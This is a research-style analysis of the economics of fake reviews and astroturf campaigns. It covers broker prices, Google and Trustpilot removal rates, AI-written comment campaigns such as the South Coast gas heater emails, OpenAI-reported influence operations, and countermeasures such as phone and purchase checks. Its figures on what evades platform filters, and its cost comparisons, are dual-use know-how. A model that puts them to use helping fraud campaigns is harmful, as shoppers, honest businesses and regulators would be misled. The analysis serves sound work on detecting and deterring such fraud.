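When a shop's average is high, a fake one-star rating moves it more than a fake five-star review does. For a shop with the lamp's 183 reviews and 4.4 average, one extra five-star review raises the average by about 0.003, while one extra one-star rating lowers it by about 0.018, roughly six times as much. Fourteen one-star ratings lower the average to 4.16, and the shop then needs 80 new five-star reviews to recover.

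Extortion also suggests that disposable accounts are cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker demands $300 and posts 20 ratings. If each rating costs $4, the attacker loses money unless more than a quarter of victims pay. At $1 each, the attacker breaks even if one victim in 15 pays. Attackers who use more than a dozen accounts on a business that has never answered them are probably paying closer to $1 than to $4 for each.

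These attackers mostly left the text blank, though a language model could add a plausible complaint to each rating for almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that the star ratings do the damage on their own. A blank rating also contains no text for a detector to analyze. But Sommar's owner doubted the ratings partly because they lacked detail, so written complaints would probably have been harder to contest.

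### How long a post survives on Google Maps

*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a systematic count of removals, whereas two removals out of 14 is a single anecdote. Reviewflowz, a company that sells review-management software, ran the study. It drew 9,048 business profiles at random from the United States and 40 European countries, excluding its own clients and the United Kingdom. It collected every review on those profiles each morning from 11 to 24 August 2026 and noted which ones had disappeared.

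Of 25,895 reviews posted between 7 and 17 August, 1.95% were gone within seven days. Older reviews disappeared much less often. Excluding a few brands with mass removals, Reviewflowz counted 3,022 deletions among 4.59 million reviews in two weeks, or less than 0.07%. A fake that survives its first week on Google Maps will probably stay up for a long time.

Deletions include honest reviews as well as fakes, so the 1.95% gives only an upper limit on how many visible fakes Google removes. If a tenth of new reviews were fake, Google removed at most about a fifth of the fakes in their first week. If a twentieth were fake, it removed at most about two fifths. The count excludes reviews that Google blocked before publication, so the total share of fakes it stops is higher.

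The study also suggests what Google's filters respond to. Reviews were most likely to disappear if they gave one star, came from first-time posters, or were on profiles with a near-perfect average. Businesses have an obvious reason to report one-star reviews, which may explain why those disappeared more often. The one aspect of wording that Reviewflowz tested had less effect. In April 2026 Google told businesses not to have staff ask for reviews that mention them by name, but reviews that named a person disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others on the same profile.

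Removals were also clustered. Four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms accounted for 1,568 of the 4,590 deletions, about a third. A business that buys fakes on Google Maps therefore faces a small, steady loss of reviews and a small chance of losing many at once. Reputifly's guarantee covered only part of either loss. If platforms removed 20 of a client's 100 reviews, Reputifly would replace six, leaving the client with about 85.

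### What one review costs, item by item

Companies that host open models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A 60-word review takes about 80 tokens, and the instructions might take another 400. At $1 per million tokens, the review would cost about a twentieth of a cent, and at $10 per million it would cost half a cent. A model that reasons at length before answering might use 3,000 tokens, which would raise the cost to about a third of a cent at the lower price and three cents at the higher one.

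A person who takes five minutes to write the same review costs $0.50 at $6 an hour and $1 at $12 an hour. These wages are assumed, but the prices of finished posts suggest the true figure can't be much higher. Which? found brokers selling reviews from £4, about $5, close to CNA's S$5. That money has to cover the poster, the account and the broker's profit as well as any writing.

On a platform that links reviews to purchases, the purchase behind each fake review costs the seller about $19.25 in He and colleagues' example of a $25 product that costs $15 to make. Occasional commissions for recruits add $0.94 on average. The recruits used their own accounts, for which the seller paid nothing separately.

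Open sites have no purchase item, and the $4 price of a post covers everything else.

| Cost item | Amazon review of a $25 product | Post on an open site |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $19.25 | $0 |
| Account, poster's pay and broker's margin | $0.94 | $4.00 |
| Text by a person | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.50–$1.00 |
| Text by a model | about $0.01 or less | about $0.01 or less |
| Total with a person writing | $20.69–$21.19 | $4.50–$5.00 |
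| Total with a model writing | about $20.20 | about $4.00 |
| Share of the cost that the model saves | 2–5% | 11–20% |
| Cost per surviving review, model writing | about $34 (40% removed) | about $5 (20% removed) |

On Amazon, the refund usually covered the recruit's writing, which the table lists as a separate expense, so the seller may save nothing on writing.

The writer's share of the cost rises as the other costs shrink. For a $10 phone case that costs $2 to make, the goods and fees come to about $3.70 before delivery, and a $1 writer would account for 18% of the total. At the bottom of the market, *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reports listings at S$1 to S$2 per review. If that is the full price of a post, a human writer would have made up between a quarter and just over half of the cost. The listings may instead be offers to people who post reviews, in which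 case S$1 to S$2 is the poster's pay, leaving S$3 to S$4 of the S$5 price for the account, the text and the supplier.

At these prices, a basic account can cost no more than S$5 if a S$5 post is to make money, and no more than S$2 where S$2 buys the whole post. Accounts with a history must cost more. But on open sites a blank account attracts little attention by itself. More than 23 million of the roughly 70 million reviews submitted to Trustpilot in 2025 came from first-time reviewers, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). When first-time reviewers write about a third of all reviews, a platform can't treat each of them as a suspect. It can only notice businesses where their share is far higher, such as the one that Which? investigated.

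Some brokers took little care over the text of reviews, even when this worked against them. Which? found that two reviewers had posted the same French review within two days of each other. In translation it read "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

### Why so few businesses buy such cheap reviews

The free-entry calculation based on Knapp's model implies that fakes at $4 each would make up 73% of reviews if each review puts $100 of profit at stake, all readers are aware, and suppliers have full tone control. Trustpilot, an open site, removed 11% of its 2025 submissions as fake. The true share is higher because Trustpilot misses some, but probably not seven times higher.

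The calculation gives 11% only if one of its two inputs is wrong. The full cost of a fake might be about $25, with legal risk, possible embarrassment and the owner's scruples adding $21 to the $4. Alternatively, the cost might really be $4 and the profit at stake only about $16, because few readers see any one review of a small business.

Cheap text has very different effects in the two cases. If a model saves $1 of a $26 cost, the share of fakes rises from 10% to 11%. If it saves $1 of a $5 cost on a review with $16 at stake, the share rises from 5% to 11%. Cheap text could therefore matter most on open sites full of small businesses, where the chance of a penalty is low and each review earns little. No published data separate the two explanations, and a mixture of them is more likely than either alone.

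### What the platforms count

Trustpilot publishes the most usable figures on fake reviews because it reports removals as a share of the reviews it receives. The share was 6.1% in 2023, according to the technology news site TechInformed. In 2024 Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fakes, which the Italian news agency 9colonne puts at 7.4% of 61 million submissions. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that it removed 7.8 million of 70 million in 2025.

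The latest widely circulated totals for Google and Amazon are for 2024. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 repeats them from a compilation by Capital One. The 2023 figures for Google and Tripadvisor come from a blog by Shapo, a company that sells review software, and deserve less trust.

| Platform | Year | Reviews removed or blocked | Share of submissions | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
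| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million | 7.4% | fake reviews |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 11% | fake reviews |
| Google | 2023 | 170 million | not published | all policy violations, including fakes |
| Google | 2024 | 240 million | not published | all policy violations, including fakes |
| Amazon | 2024 | over 275 million | not published | fake reviews |
| Tripadvisor | 2023 | 2 million | 6.3% | fake reviews |
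| Yelp | 2024 | about 3.8 million | 18% | reviews the software didn't recommend |
| Yelp | 2025 | nearly 500,000 | about 2% | suspected AI-written reviews |

The rows can't be added up or ranked, because each platform counts something different. Google's total includes honest reviews with abusive language. Yelp's 18% includes reviews that its software classified as unreliable but that aren't necessarily fake. Yelp's share of suspected AI-written reviews assumes that people submitted about as many reviews in 2025 as in 2024.

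Most of Google's removals seem to happen before anyone sees the review. In the Reviewflowz sample, 1.95% of reviews disappeared within their first week. At that rate, about 20 million of the roughly one billion Google Maps reviews posted in 2025 would have disappeared that quickly, a small fraction of the 240 million removals Google reported for 2024. The comparison is only approximate because the sample is American and European and the years differ. A supplier's main risk on Google is therefore probably that a post never appears.

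Platforms spend more on policing reviews than fraudsters spend on posting fakes. Trustpilot spent over $50 million on this in 2024, according to 9colonne, or about $11 for each fake it removed and $0.82 for each review it received. A fake on an open site costs its buyer only about $4, though Trustpilot's spending also covers checking honest reviews. Amazon spent over $500 million in one year and employed 8,000 people on the problem.

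### Why removals rise when fraud doesn't

The share of reviews that a platform removes depends on three quantities:

removed share = f × d + (1 − f) × p

Here f is the share of submissions that are fake, d is the share of fakes that the platform catches, and p is its false-positive rate. The platform publishes only the left-hand side.

The share of submissions that Trustpilot identified as fake rose from 7.4% to 11%, which could reflect more fraud, better detection or more false positives. Assuming no false positives, the fake share of submissions rose from about 9% to 14% if Trustpilot caught 80% of fakes in both years. If 12% of submissions were instead fake in both years, its catch rate rose from about 62% to 92%. An increase of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would explain about a quarter of the rise.

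Better detection can lead to more fake reviews being posted and removed, because suppliers who guarantee their work post again when a platform deletes a review. If they repost until one stays up, each surviving fake leaves an average of 1.5 removed ones at a catch rate of 60% and four at 80%. The higher catch rate would then produce more than two and a half times as many removals, even if clients ordered no more reviews. Reputifly's 30% guarantee produces a weaker version of the same effect.

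Both causes seem to have contributed. TechInformed links the 2024 increase to more content as well as better detection, and reports that automatic removals grew by 53% that year after Trustpilot improved its systems. In 2025, software still made about 90% of the removals. Business Quarter reports that Trustpilot's public warnings about persistent offenders rose by only 20%, to 10,338, while removals rose by 73%. If fraud had grown by 73% because more businesses were buying, warnings would probably have risen more. But existing buyers may have ordered more, and warnings may lag behind.

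Trustpilot blames bad actors who use AI to scale up their methods. Its business depends on trust in its ratings, so it gains from reporting a large threat that it has under control. Italy's competition authority fined it €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, a decision that Trustpilot disputes. The removal figures may still be right, but these are reasons to want an outside check.

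Demand for fake reviews could also have grown for reasons unrelated to the cost of text. Chatbots now recommend businesses and draw on review sites to do so. In research for Trustpilot, Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. A business that wants chatbots to recommend it has a new reason to buy fake reviews there, even if their price has not changed.

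An outside tester could measure d directly by posting a known set of harmless test reviews and counting how many stay up, much as Which? did on a small scale. A platform could also run its current filter on archived reviews from 2021 and compare the result with this year's. If the filter found far fewer fakes in the old reviews, fraud must have grown or changed its form.

### How many reviews a machine wrote

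Estimates of the AI-written share are scarcer than removal totals and mostly come from detectors. The share that a detector flags has to be corrected for its errors:

AI-written share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In Knight and colleagues' Yelp data, ZeroGPT flagged 1.5% of reviews written before ChatGPT existed, which can serve as its false-positive rate. It flagged 2.3% of reviews from July 2023. The share of that month's reviews that were AI-written was about 0.9% if ZeroGPT caught 90% of machine text, or about 1.6% if it caught half.

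Yelp flagged about 2% of the reviews submitted in 2025 as suspected AI-written. If its software caught only half of them, the share would be nearer 5%. Yelp's estimate and that of Knight and colleagues come from different software and different sets of reviews, since Knight and colleagues saw only published reviews. The two estimates are consistent with slow growth to a few per cent, but also with almost any other trend within that range.

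An AI-written share of a few per cent would also be far below the share of fakes on most open sites. If the AI-written share is that low, either people still write most fakes or detectors miss many machine-written ones. It is quite possible that detectors miss many short reviews, since GPTZero missed up to a fifth of some kinds. Some AI-written reviews are also honest, though how many is unknown.

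### Whether anything changed when text became cheap

If cheap AI-generated text had set off a wave of fraud, review removals should have jumped on several platforms at about the same time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and prices for capable models fell sharply over the next two years. According to Shapo, removals grew in 2023 by 45% at Google and 50% at Tripadvisor, which looks like a response to ChatGPT. But Google's removals grew by another 41% in 2024, so its 2023 growth was not unusual. Trustpilot's large jump came in 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT.

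The effect could have reached platforms at different times, since each has its own suppliers. Travel's recovery from the pandemic would also have brought Tripadvisor more reviews of every kind in 2023. Two or three annual figures per platform are too few to distinguish a break from ordinary growth. Lerman and colleagues' weekly comparison of Trustpilot reviews showed no break, though it would have missed a small rise.

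The cost figures are a reason to expect only a modest break, since a model saves a seller almost nothing on Amazon and perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the price of a post on open sites. A jump is most likely on sites where anyone can post for free and businesses fake their own reviews, like Sgcarmart before it considered checking phone numbers, but those sites don't publish removal figures over time.

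Suppliers' order books would be better evidence, because they include orders whether or not a platform later catches the reviews. Reputifly sold packages for about three years, while capable models were becoming cheap, and it has to know its proceeds in order to give them away. If Singapore's regulator published the company's monthly sales and prices, they would show whether orders rose or prices fell as the text became nearly free.

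## Astroturf campaigns outside review sites

The payoff of a campaign aimed at a regulator or at voters is a decision or a shift in opinion, rather than a higher star average or more sales. Most of the cost formula still applies, because the organiser pays for identities and posting and risks removal and penalties. The purchase cost (P) is zero, as on open review sites.

### The net neutrality comments

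In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, took public comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

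In 2017, the industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that sent the FCC more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against repeal, nearly matching the campaign's volume without a language model. Investigators did not identify who sent another 1.6 million fake comments opposing repeal.

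The industry's fakes cost about 49 cents each. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. They copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach. The identity (A) was therefore the essential input.

The campaign spent 49 cents per comment in total, so it can't have paid anyone to spend five minutes on each one, which would have added $0.50 to $1 per comment at the wages assumed earlier for reviews. Writing 8.5 million separate texts by hand would have cost $4.25 million to $8.5 million. A model could write that many review-length texts for roughly $4,000 to $41,000. Using one would hardly have reduced Broadband for America's bill, but it would have made it affordable to submit a different text under every name.

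Four years later, three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines, slightly more than the campaign had cost. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for organising them through the advocacy platform CiviClick. He did not answer questions about who paid or how much, according to *AI-Generated Comments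 Swayed California Air Decision*, a Government Technology reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

The evidence that a model wrote the emails is weak. CiviClick advertises itself as AI-powered and offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, but Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that its chief executive denies using them in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and did not definitively conclude that they were AI-generated.

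There is better evidence that some of the named senders never sent anything. Staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied. Two had sent a message, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. With so few replies, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. To estimate it within five percentage points, the district would need about 380 replies, which would mean contacting some 13,000 people at the same response rate.

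CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If every email was authorised, about one in 25 of them agreed to send one, which is possible. But several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and another thanked the head of the agency for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area gives firmer evidence of unauthorised emails, though not of AI writing. Opponents of air pollution rules used a similar platform, Speak4, to email members of the regional air board. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).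 The Sierra Club, an environmental group that wants an investigation, also reports that the Common Sense Coalition, a group set up by the Bay Area Council, organised the campaign.

Nobody can say whether the South Coast emails changed the vote. Agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored article, and he has his own services to sell. The board was under other pressure too. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people attended the meeting.

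### Influence operations on social media

An influence operation is a covert campaign, often run by a state or its contractors, to shift public opinion. OpenAI publishes reports on the operations it finds among its users, including *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The table covers four of these operations, using OpenAI's names except for the Chinese "cyber special operations", which is the operators' own term.

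| Operation | Aim | Output and accounts | Measured audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar | Praise Russia and criticise Ukraine | Batches of comments, posted by X and Telegram accounts, many with tens of thousands of followers | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch |
| Trolling Stone, run by Russian speakers and a user in Pakistan | Defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Pages posing as news outlets, and fake accounts with orders to post 20 times a day | Typically a few hundred followers per page and fewer than ten reactions per post |
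| Cyber special operations, linked to Chinese law enforcement | Discredit dissidents and Japan's prime minister | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, by one unit's count | Fewer than 150 posts got over 300 shares or comments |
| Tech and Tariffs, probably from China | Criticise US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments in bulk, posted on X | Little or no visible engagement |

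Fish Food comes closest to a controlled test of whether a post's text or the account's reach matters more. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57.

Six tweets from one prompt are unlikely to differ enough in quality to explain a 2,600-fold gap in views. However, the texts did differ a little, and OpenAI has an interest in finding that its model's writing did not cause the propaganda to spread.

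An operator with only small accounts would need about 2,600 tweets, at 57 views each, to match the popular tweet's views. Generating them would cost about $1 to $13. At the 20 posts a day that Trolling Stone required, one account would take more than four months to post them all, mostly to the same few hundred followers.

The Chinese figures come from status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to polish. Fewer than 0.3% of the unit's posts passed 300 shares or comments. That low figure is believable because people who write such reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate their results.

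In the same case, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign evidently went ahead without it, because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit a report on its progress. According to the user, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this or establish which model, if any, wrote the posts. Few people saw them. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

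Trolling Stone had more success with regional news sites in Argentina, which published some of its articles, than with its own pages. In October 2026, OpenAI described two more operations that relied on appearing respectable. An Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know who employed them. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research, not AI-generated text, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught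 Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

A budget drawn up for Rybar also suggests that text is a small part of a campaign's cost. Its most ambitious proposal, for interference in Africa, would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Such proposals covered local agents and large events as well as online work. A million short texts would cost at most about $5,000.

### What a spread of tones could add

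If 20,000 residents send the same letter, an official can sort the copies in minutes and treat them as one organisation's view. Tone control would let an organiser give each name a different opinion. One resident might be mildly worried about repair bills, another might want cleaner air but dislike the fee, and a third might be furious. Large open models can already write texts that rank correctly from mild to strong, which is accurate enough for letters because they don't have to match a star rating.

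How much fine-grained tone control would help such a campaign depends on how officials use the letters. If they only count those for and against, a furious letter counts the same as a mild one, and a mixed one may not count at all. If officials filed a fifth of 20,000 letters as neutral, the campaign would lose 4,000 apparent opponents. It could avoid that loss by varying the wording and reasons while keeping every letter opposed, which takes much less control over tone. Varying the strength of opinion would help more if officials read a sample and judge whether it sounds like the public.

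Officials would struggle to recognise an unnatural spread of tones. A review site can compare one shop's reviews with millions of others, but an agency that usually gets a few comments has no record of how strongly 20,000 honest residents would write. The number of emails would still be unusual, whatever their mixture of tones.

There is no evidence that any of these campaigns deliberately mixed mild, mixed and strong opinions. Data Center Bandwagon, the other operation in OpenAI's June report, came closest. Its operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, but OpenAI describes no attempt to vary how strongly these supposed speakers felt. The operators of Tech and Tariffs asked for fixed numbers of short comments in a colloquial tone. Trolling Stone's material typically praised Rudnev or attacked the courts. Its operators removed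 em-dashes from at least one article, apparently to hide that a model had written it.

This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because OpenAI sees only the requests made to its own models, not those made to open-weight ones.

### Detection and payoff compared with reviews

OpenAI linked most of these operations to public posts by comparing its models' output with what appeared online. That method fails when the text comes from an open-weight model, so investigators must rely on evidence from the accounts that posted it. The X accounts linked to Tech and Tariffs all dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and quoted the same post within hours of one another. Some of the supposedly Argentinian news pages had managers in Armenia, Pakistan and Uruguay. Review platforms look for similar signs.

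Comments sent by email need no account, and a name may appear only once, so investigators can't look for shared reviewers as they can with sellers on Amazon. They can check the sending address and ask the named person whether they sent the comment. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Lambency's fake reviews were discovered in a similar way, when a customer found her name on one.

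| | Product reviews | Comments to an agency | Social media campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest thing to obtain | Accounts, plus purchases on closed sites | Names of real residents | Accounts that people follow |
| Job of the text | Persuade a shopper and fit the stars | Look like one resident's own view | Get people to read and share it |
| Payoff | A little extra profit from each fake | One decision, won or lost | A change in opinion, rarely measured |
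| Useful warning signs | Shared reviewers, bursts of posts | Shared sending addresses, denials by named senders | Matching creation dates, coordinated posts |

A comment campaign can save an industry far more than it costs. The South Coast rules would have affected an estimated 10 million appliances. If owners had replaced only a tenth of them with gas models at the lowest fee, $50, the fees would have totaled $50 million. At the 2017 price of 49 cents each, 20,000 emails would cost about $10,000. The industry would break even if the emails raised the chance of defeating the rules by 0.02 percentage points, or by 2 points if the campaign cost $1 million.

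With stakes like these, the price of text hardly affects whether a campaign goes ahead. Cheap text could matter more in smaller disputes, where organisers want a few thousand distinct letters but can't afford writers. Very small campaigns don't need generated text, since one person can write a dozen letters in an hour.

Contractors may have different incentives from their clients. Trolling Stone's instructions required 20 posts a day from each account and daily progress updates, and OpenAI judged that the operation's activity was designed more to look like engagement than to achieve it. A contractor with a quota benefits from cheap text even if nobody reads the posts, so astroturfing can increase without becoming more influential.

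Fake comments also make officials trust honest ones less, much as fake reviews make shoppers distrust honest sellers. People also use AI to write honest comments. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that turns one resident's objection to housing projects into a comment on every project under review. The resident holds the opinion, but an official could easily mistake the comments for an astroturf campaign.

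SB 1159, California's response to AI-written comments, became law on 30 September 2026 and excludes AI systems from the legal definition of a "person" under the state's public records and open meetings laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The bill's first version also covered environmental reviews and rule-making, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The law does not help agencies determine whether the resident named on an email agreed to send it, which is the issue in the Los Angeles and Bay Area complaints.

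## Evidence on countermeasures

A review site has to check whether each new account is genuine, much as an agency that receives an email in a resident's name has to check whether the resident agreed to it. Platforms and regulators can raise the cost of each fake review that stays up or reduce the number of readers it persuades. The cost formula can be used to compare the measures that raise the cost.

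### A dollar on the account against text at ten times the price

By the earlier estimates, a machine-written fake review of a $25 product costs its buyer about $4.01 on an open site and about $20.20 on Amazon. If the open site removes 20% of fakes and Amazon removes 40%, the cost of each fake that stays up rises to $5.01 and $33.67, respectively. The table shows how much each measure would add to those costs.

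| Measure | Cost item | Added on an open site | Added on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ten times dearer (10 cents, up from 1) | Text | $0.11 | $0.15 |
| Ten more removals per hundred fakes | Removals | $0.72 | $6.73 |
| $1 more for each account or post | Account or poster's pay | $1.25 | $1.67 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $53,088 penalty for 28 posts | Legal risk | $2.37 | $3.16 |
| A purchase of a $25 product behind each review | Purchase | $24.06 | already in place |

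The 1-in-1,000 chance is invented. The figure of 28 posts is roughly what a S$139 package would buy at S$5 each. The removals row is an upper limit because many fake reviews earn something before a platform deletes them.

Adding a dollar to the account cost of a fake review raises the review's total cost by about eleven times as much as a tenfold increase in the price of its text, if the text costs one cent. One cent is a high estimate of what a model charges for a short review. At a twentieth of a cent, the dollar adds more than 200 times as much. Measures aimed at the text can't add much more than a dollar per review, because a broker who lost access to every language model could go back to paying people $0.50 to $1 for each one.

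The free-entry calculation estimates how these costs affect the volume of fakes. Trustpilot's 11% share of fake reviews is consistent with either a full cost of $25 per fake and $100 of profit at stake, or a full cost of $4 and $16 at stake. Adding a dollar to the cost of each fake would cut the share to 10% if a fake costs $25 and to 5% if it costs $4. If the text alone became ten times as expensive, the share would stay at 11% for a $25 fake and fall to about 10.5% for a $4 fake.

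### Purchase checks and limits on who may post

Requiring a purchase adds more to the cost of a fake review than any other countermeasure in the table. The hotel study by Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, which compared a site where anyone could post a review with one where only customers could, is good evidence that the requirement works.

In Overgoor and colleagues' search of Amazon's 2023 reviews, five-star reviews with a verified purchase were roughly a third less likely to look recruited than five-star reviews overall, so requiring a purchase is useful but far from a guarantee. The requirement protects businesses from rivals' fake negative reviews better than it protects shoppers from fake praise, because a seller can refund the reviewers it recruits, but nobody refunds an attacker who buys a rival's product. It is weaker for services, because the business issues both the invoice and the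 refund.

Some sites instead restrict which accounts can post reviews. Amazon requires reviewers to have spent at least $50 there in the past year, though refunded purchases help recruits reach that threshold. Other sites check a phone number, and Sgcarmart may do so too. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a University of Cambridge study, tracked the prices that suppliers charge to get a fake account through phone verification. The average was about $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and the rules on buying them are stricter.

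A phone check would therefore add about $0.10 to the cost of a blank account on a British site, a tenth of the $1 in the table, and nearly $5 on a Japanese site. Fraudsters can spread that cost over several reviews if the site doesn't remove the account. On these figures, a government's rules on selling SIM cards may raise the price of a fake review more than anything the review site does.

### The case against strict verification

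Strict checks also turn away honest reviewers, including some who know things that buyers don't. In a case they brought in May 2026, the United States and Illinois allege that Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area firm, posed as thousands of local repair businesses that didn't exist. People who went to the listed addresses found a doughnut shop, a wine bar or a town fountain. They had bought nothing, so a site that took reviews only from customers would have barred the people best placed to warn others. It would also bar someone who walked out after a quote doubled on the doorstep.

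Checking that reviewers are real customers hurts small sellers more than large ones. A chain can connect its tills to a review site, which then invites every customer automatically, while a café that takes cash has no record of who its customers were. The checks also take time, and honest customers, who write reviews for free, may give up where a paid recruit would not.

A small business with fewer honest reviews is also easier to attack. If a café has ten honest reviews averaging 4.4 stars, one fake one-star rating lowers the average by 0.31. If the check had put off three of the ten customers, the same rating would lower it by 0.43. The check helps the café only if it stops enough attackers to make up for the lost reviews. Nobody has published figures on how many honest reviewers such checks put off, but first-time reviewers write about a third of all reviews on Trustpilot, so the checks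 could put off many of them.

Inviting only confirmed customers to post doesn't guarantee honest reviews either. Feefo, a British company that collects reviews this way, is one of five businesses whose review practices the CMA is investigating, though the CMA has reached no conclusion about any of them. A site could avoid most of these harms by accepting both verified and unverified reviews, labeling them, and averaging the two groups separately. Unverified fakes would still mislead some people, but honest reviewers without a receipt could still post.

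### Removal sweeps and warnings on business pages

The best evidence that removals hurt sellers is He and colleagues' study of Amazon's review purge in March 2020. Sellers whose campaigns overlapped with the purge did not get the improvement in sales rank that other sellers who recruited reviewers got, so a well-timed purge removes most of the benefit the seller paid for.

Amazon's usual deletions of fake reviews mostly come too late to hurt sellers much. Finding the same fakes in the first week would do far more damage. Sweeps also delete honest reviews, and outsiders can't tell how many.

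A warning on a business's page raises legal risk in the broad sense, because the business faces a public penalty as well as losing the review. The George Mason University study of Yelp's banners suggests that this penalty is real, though it deters fraud only where detection is likely enough.

Google and Amazon have promised the CMA to do more about fake reviews. In January 2025, Google undertook to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses it catches using them, and to delete all reviews of the worst offenders for six months or more. Amazon made its own commitments in June 2025, after an investigation that had begun several years earlier; Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, summarises them. Both companies made these promises under the older consumer law, and neither was fined.

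If obvious fake reviews can trigger a warning banner on a business, a competitor can buy some to sabotage it. He et al. raised the same objection to banning sellers. A platform can reduce the risk by looking for evidence that the business itself paid for the reviews, such as refunds to reviewers.

### Following accounts to the broker

Software that links accounts through shared reviewers, devices and addresses raises both the removal rate and the cost of accounts. In the detector tests, it did better than software that analyzes review text. It also helps investigators find a supplier, whose records can then identify the buyers.

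In the Reputifly case, nearly every client that Singapore's regulator first approached admitted buying fake reviews. A regulator could expect far fewer admissions from testing businesses one at a time. The evidence came from customer relationships, which rewording the reviews could not hide.

Lawsuits against brokers are meant to make fake reviews more expensive, since the recruit's pay and the broker's margin have to cover the risk of a judgment. In July 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that recruited reviewers. One group had over 43,000 members before Meta removed it. The same year, a man who had sold fake app reviews in bulk to Roomster, a site for finding rooms and flatmates, agreed to pay the FTC and several US states $100,000. Roomster settled in 2023 for a judgment of $36.2 million and $10.9 million in civil penalties, but the authorities agreed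 to suspend the rest once it paid $1.6 million because it couldn't afford more.

Nobody has published a comparison of broker prices before and after such a suit, so its deterrent effect is unknown. New Facebook groups quickly replaced those that vanished, which isn't encouraging. Closing a group does the broker little harm if its members move to the next one, and a defendant abroad may never pay. Osborne notes that many people in the Canadian trade are outside Canada, and also wants legal duties for social media companies, including stricter bans on search terms and better checks on advertisers. These duties would slow each attempt to recruit, whereas a lawsuit stops one group.

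### Labels and awareness campaigns

Warning labels and awareness campaigns reduce what a fake review earns without changing what it costs to produce. In Akesson and colleagues' mock shop, a warning banner cut the harm from fake reviews by 44%, the largest measured effect. Osborne, by contrast, concludes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews.

The two can both be right, because the banner appeared on the page while shoppers were choosing, whereas a general campaign asks them to spot fakes for themselves weeks later. Readers in the Nottingham test couldn't spot fakes, and in Knapp's model sellers respond to warier shoppers with milder praise. The most useful label would therefore tell shoppers something they can't work out alone, such as that the platform has deleted a fifth of a product's reviews.

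People who post fake reviews won't voluntarily label them as AI-written, so a voluntary label would fall mainly on honest reviewers, such as a hotel guest who had her notes translated. Knight and colleagues found that readers trust a review less once they learn that ChatGPT wrote it, so the label could make honest reviews less credible. Platforms that used detectors to apply the label would have the same problem.

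### Hidden marks in generated text

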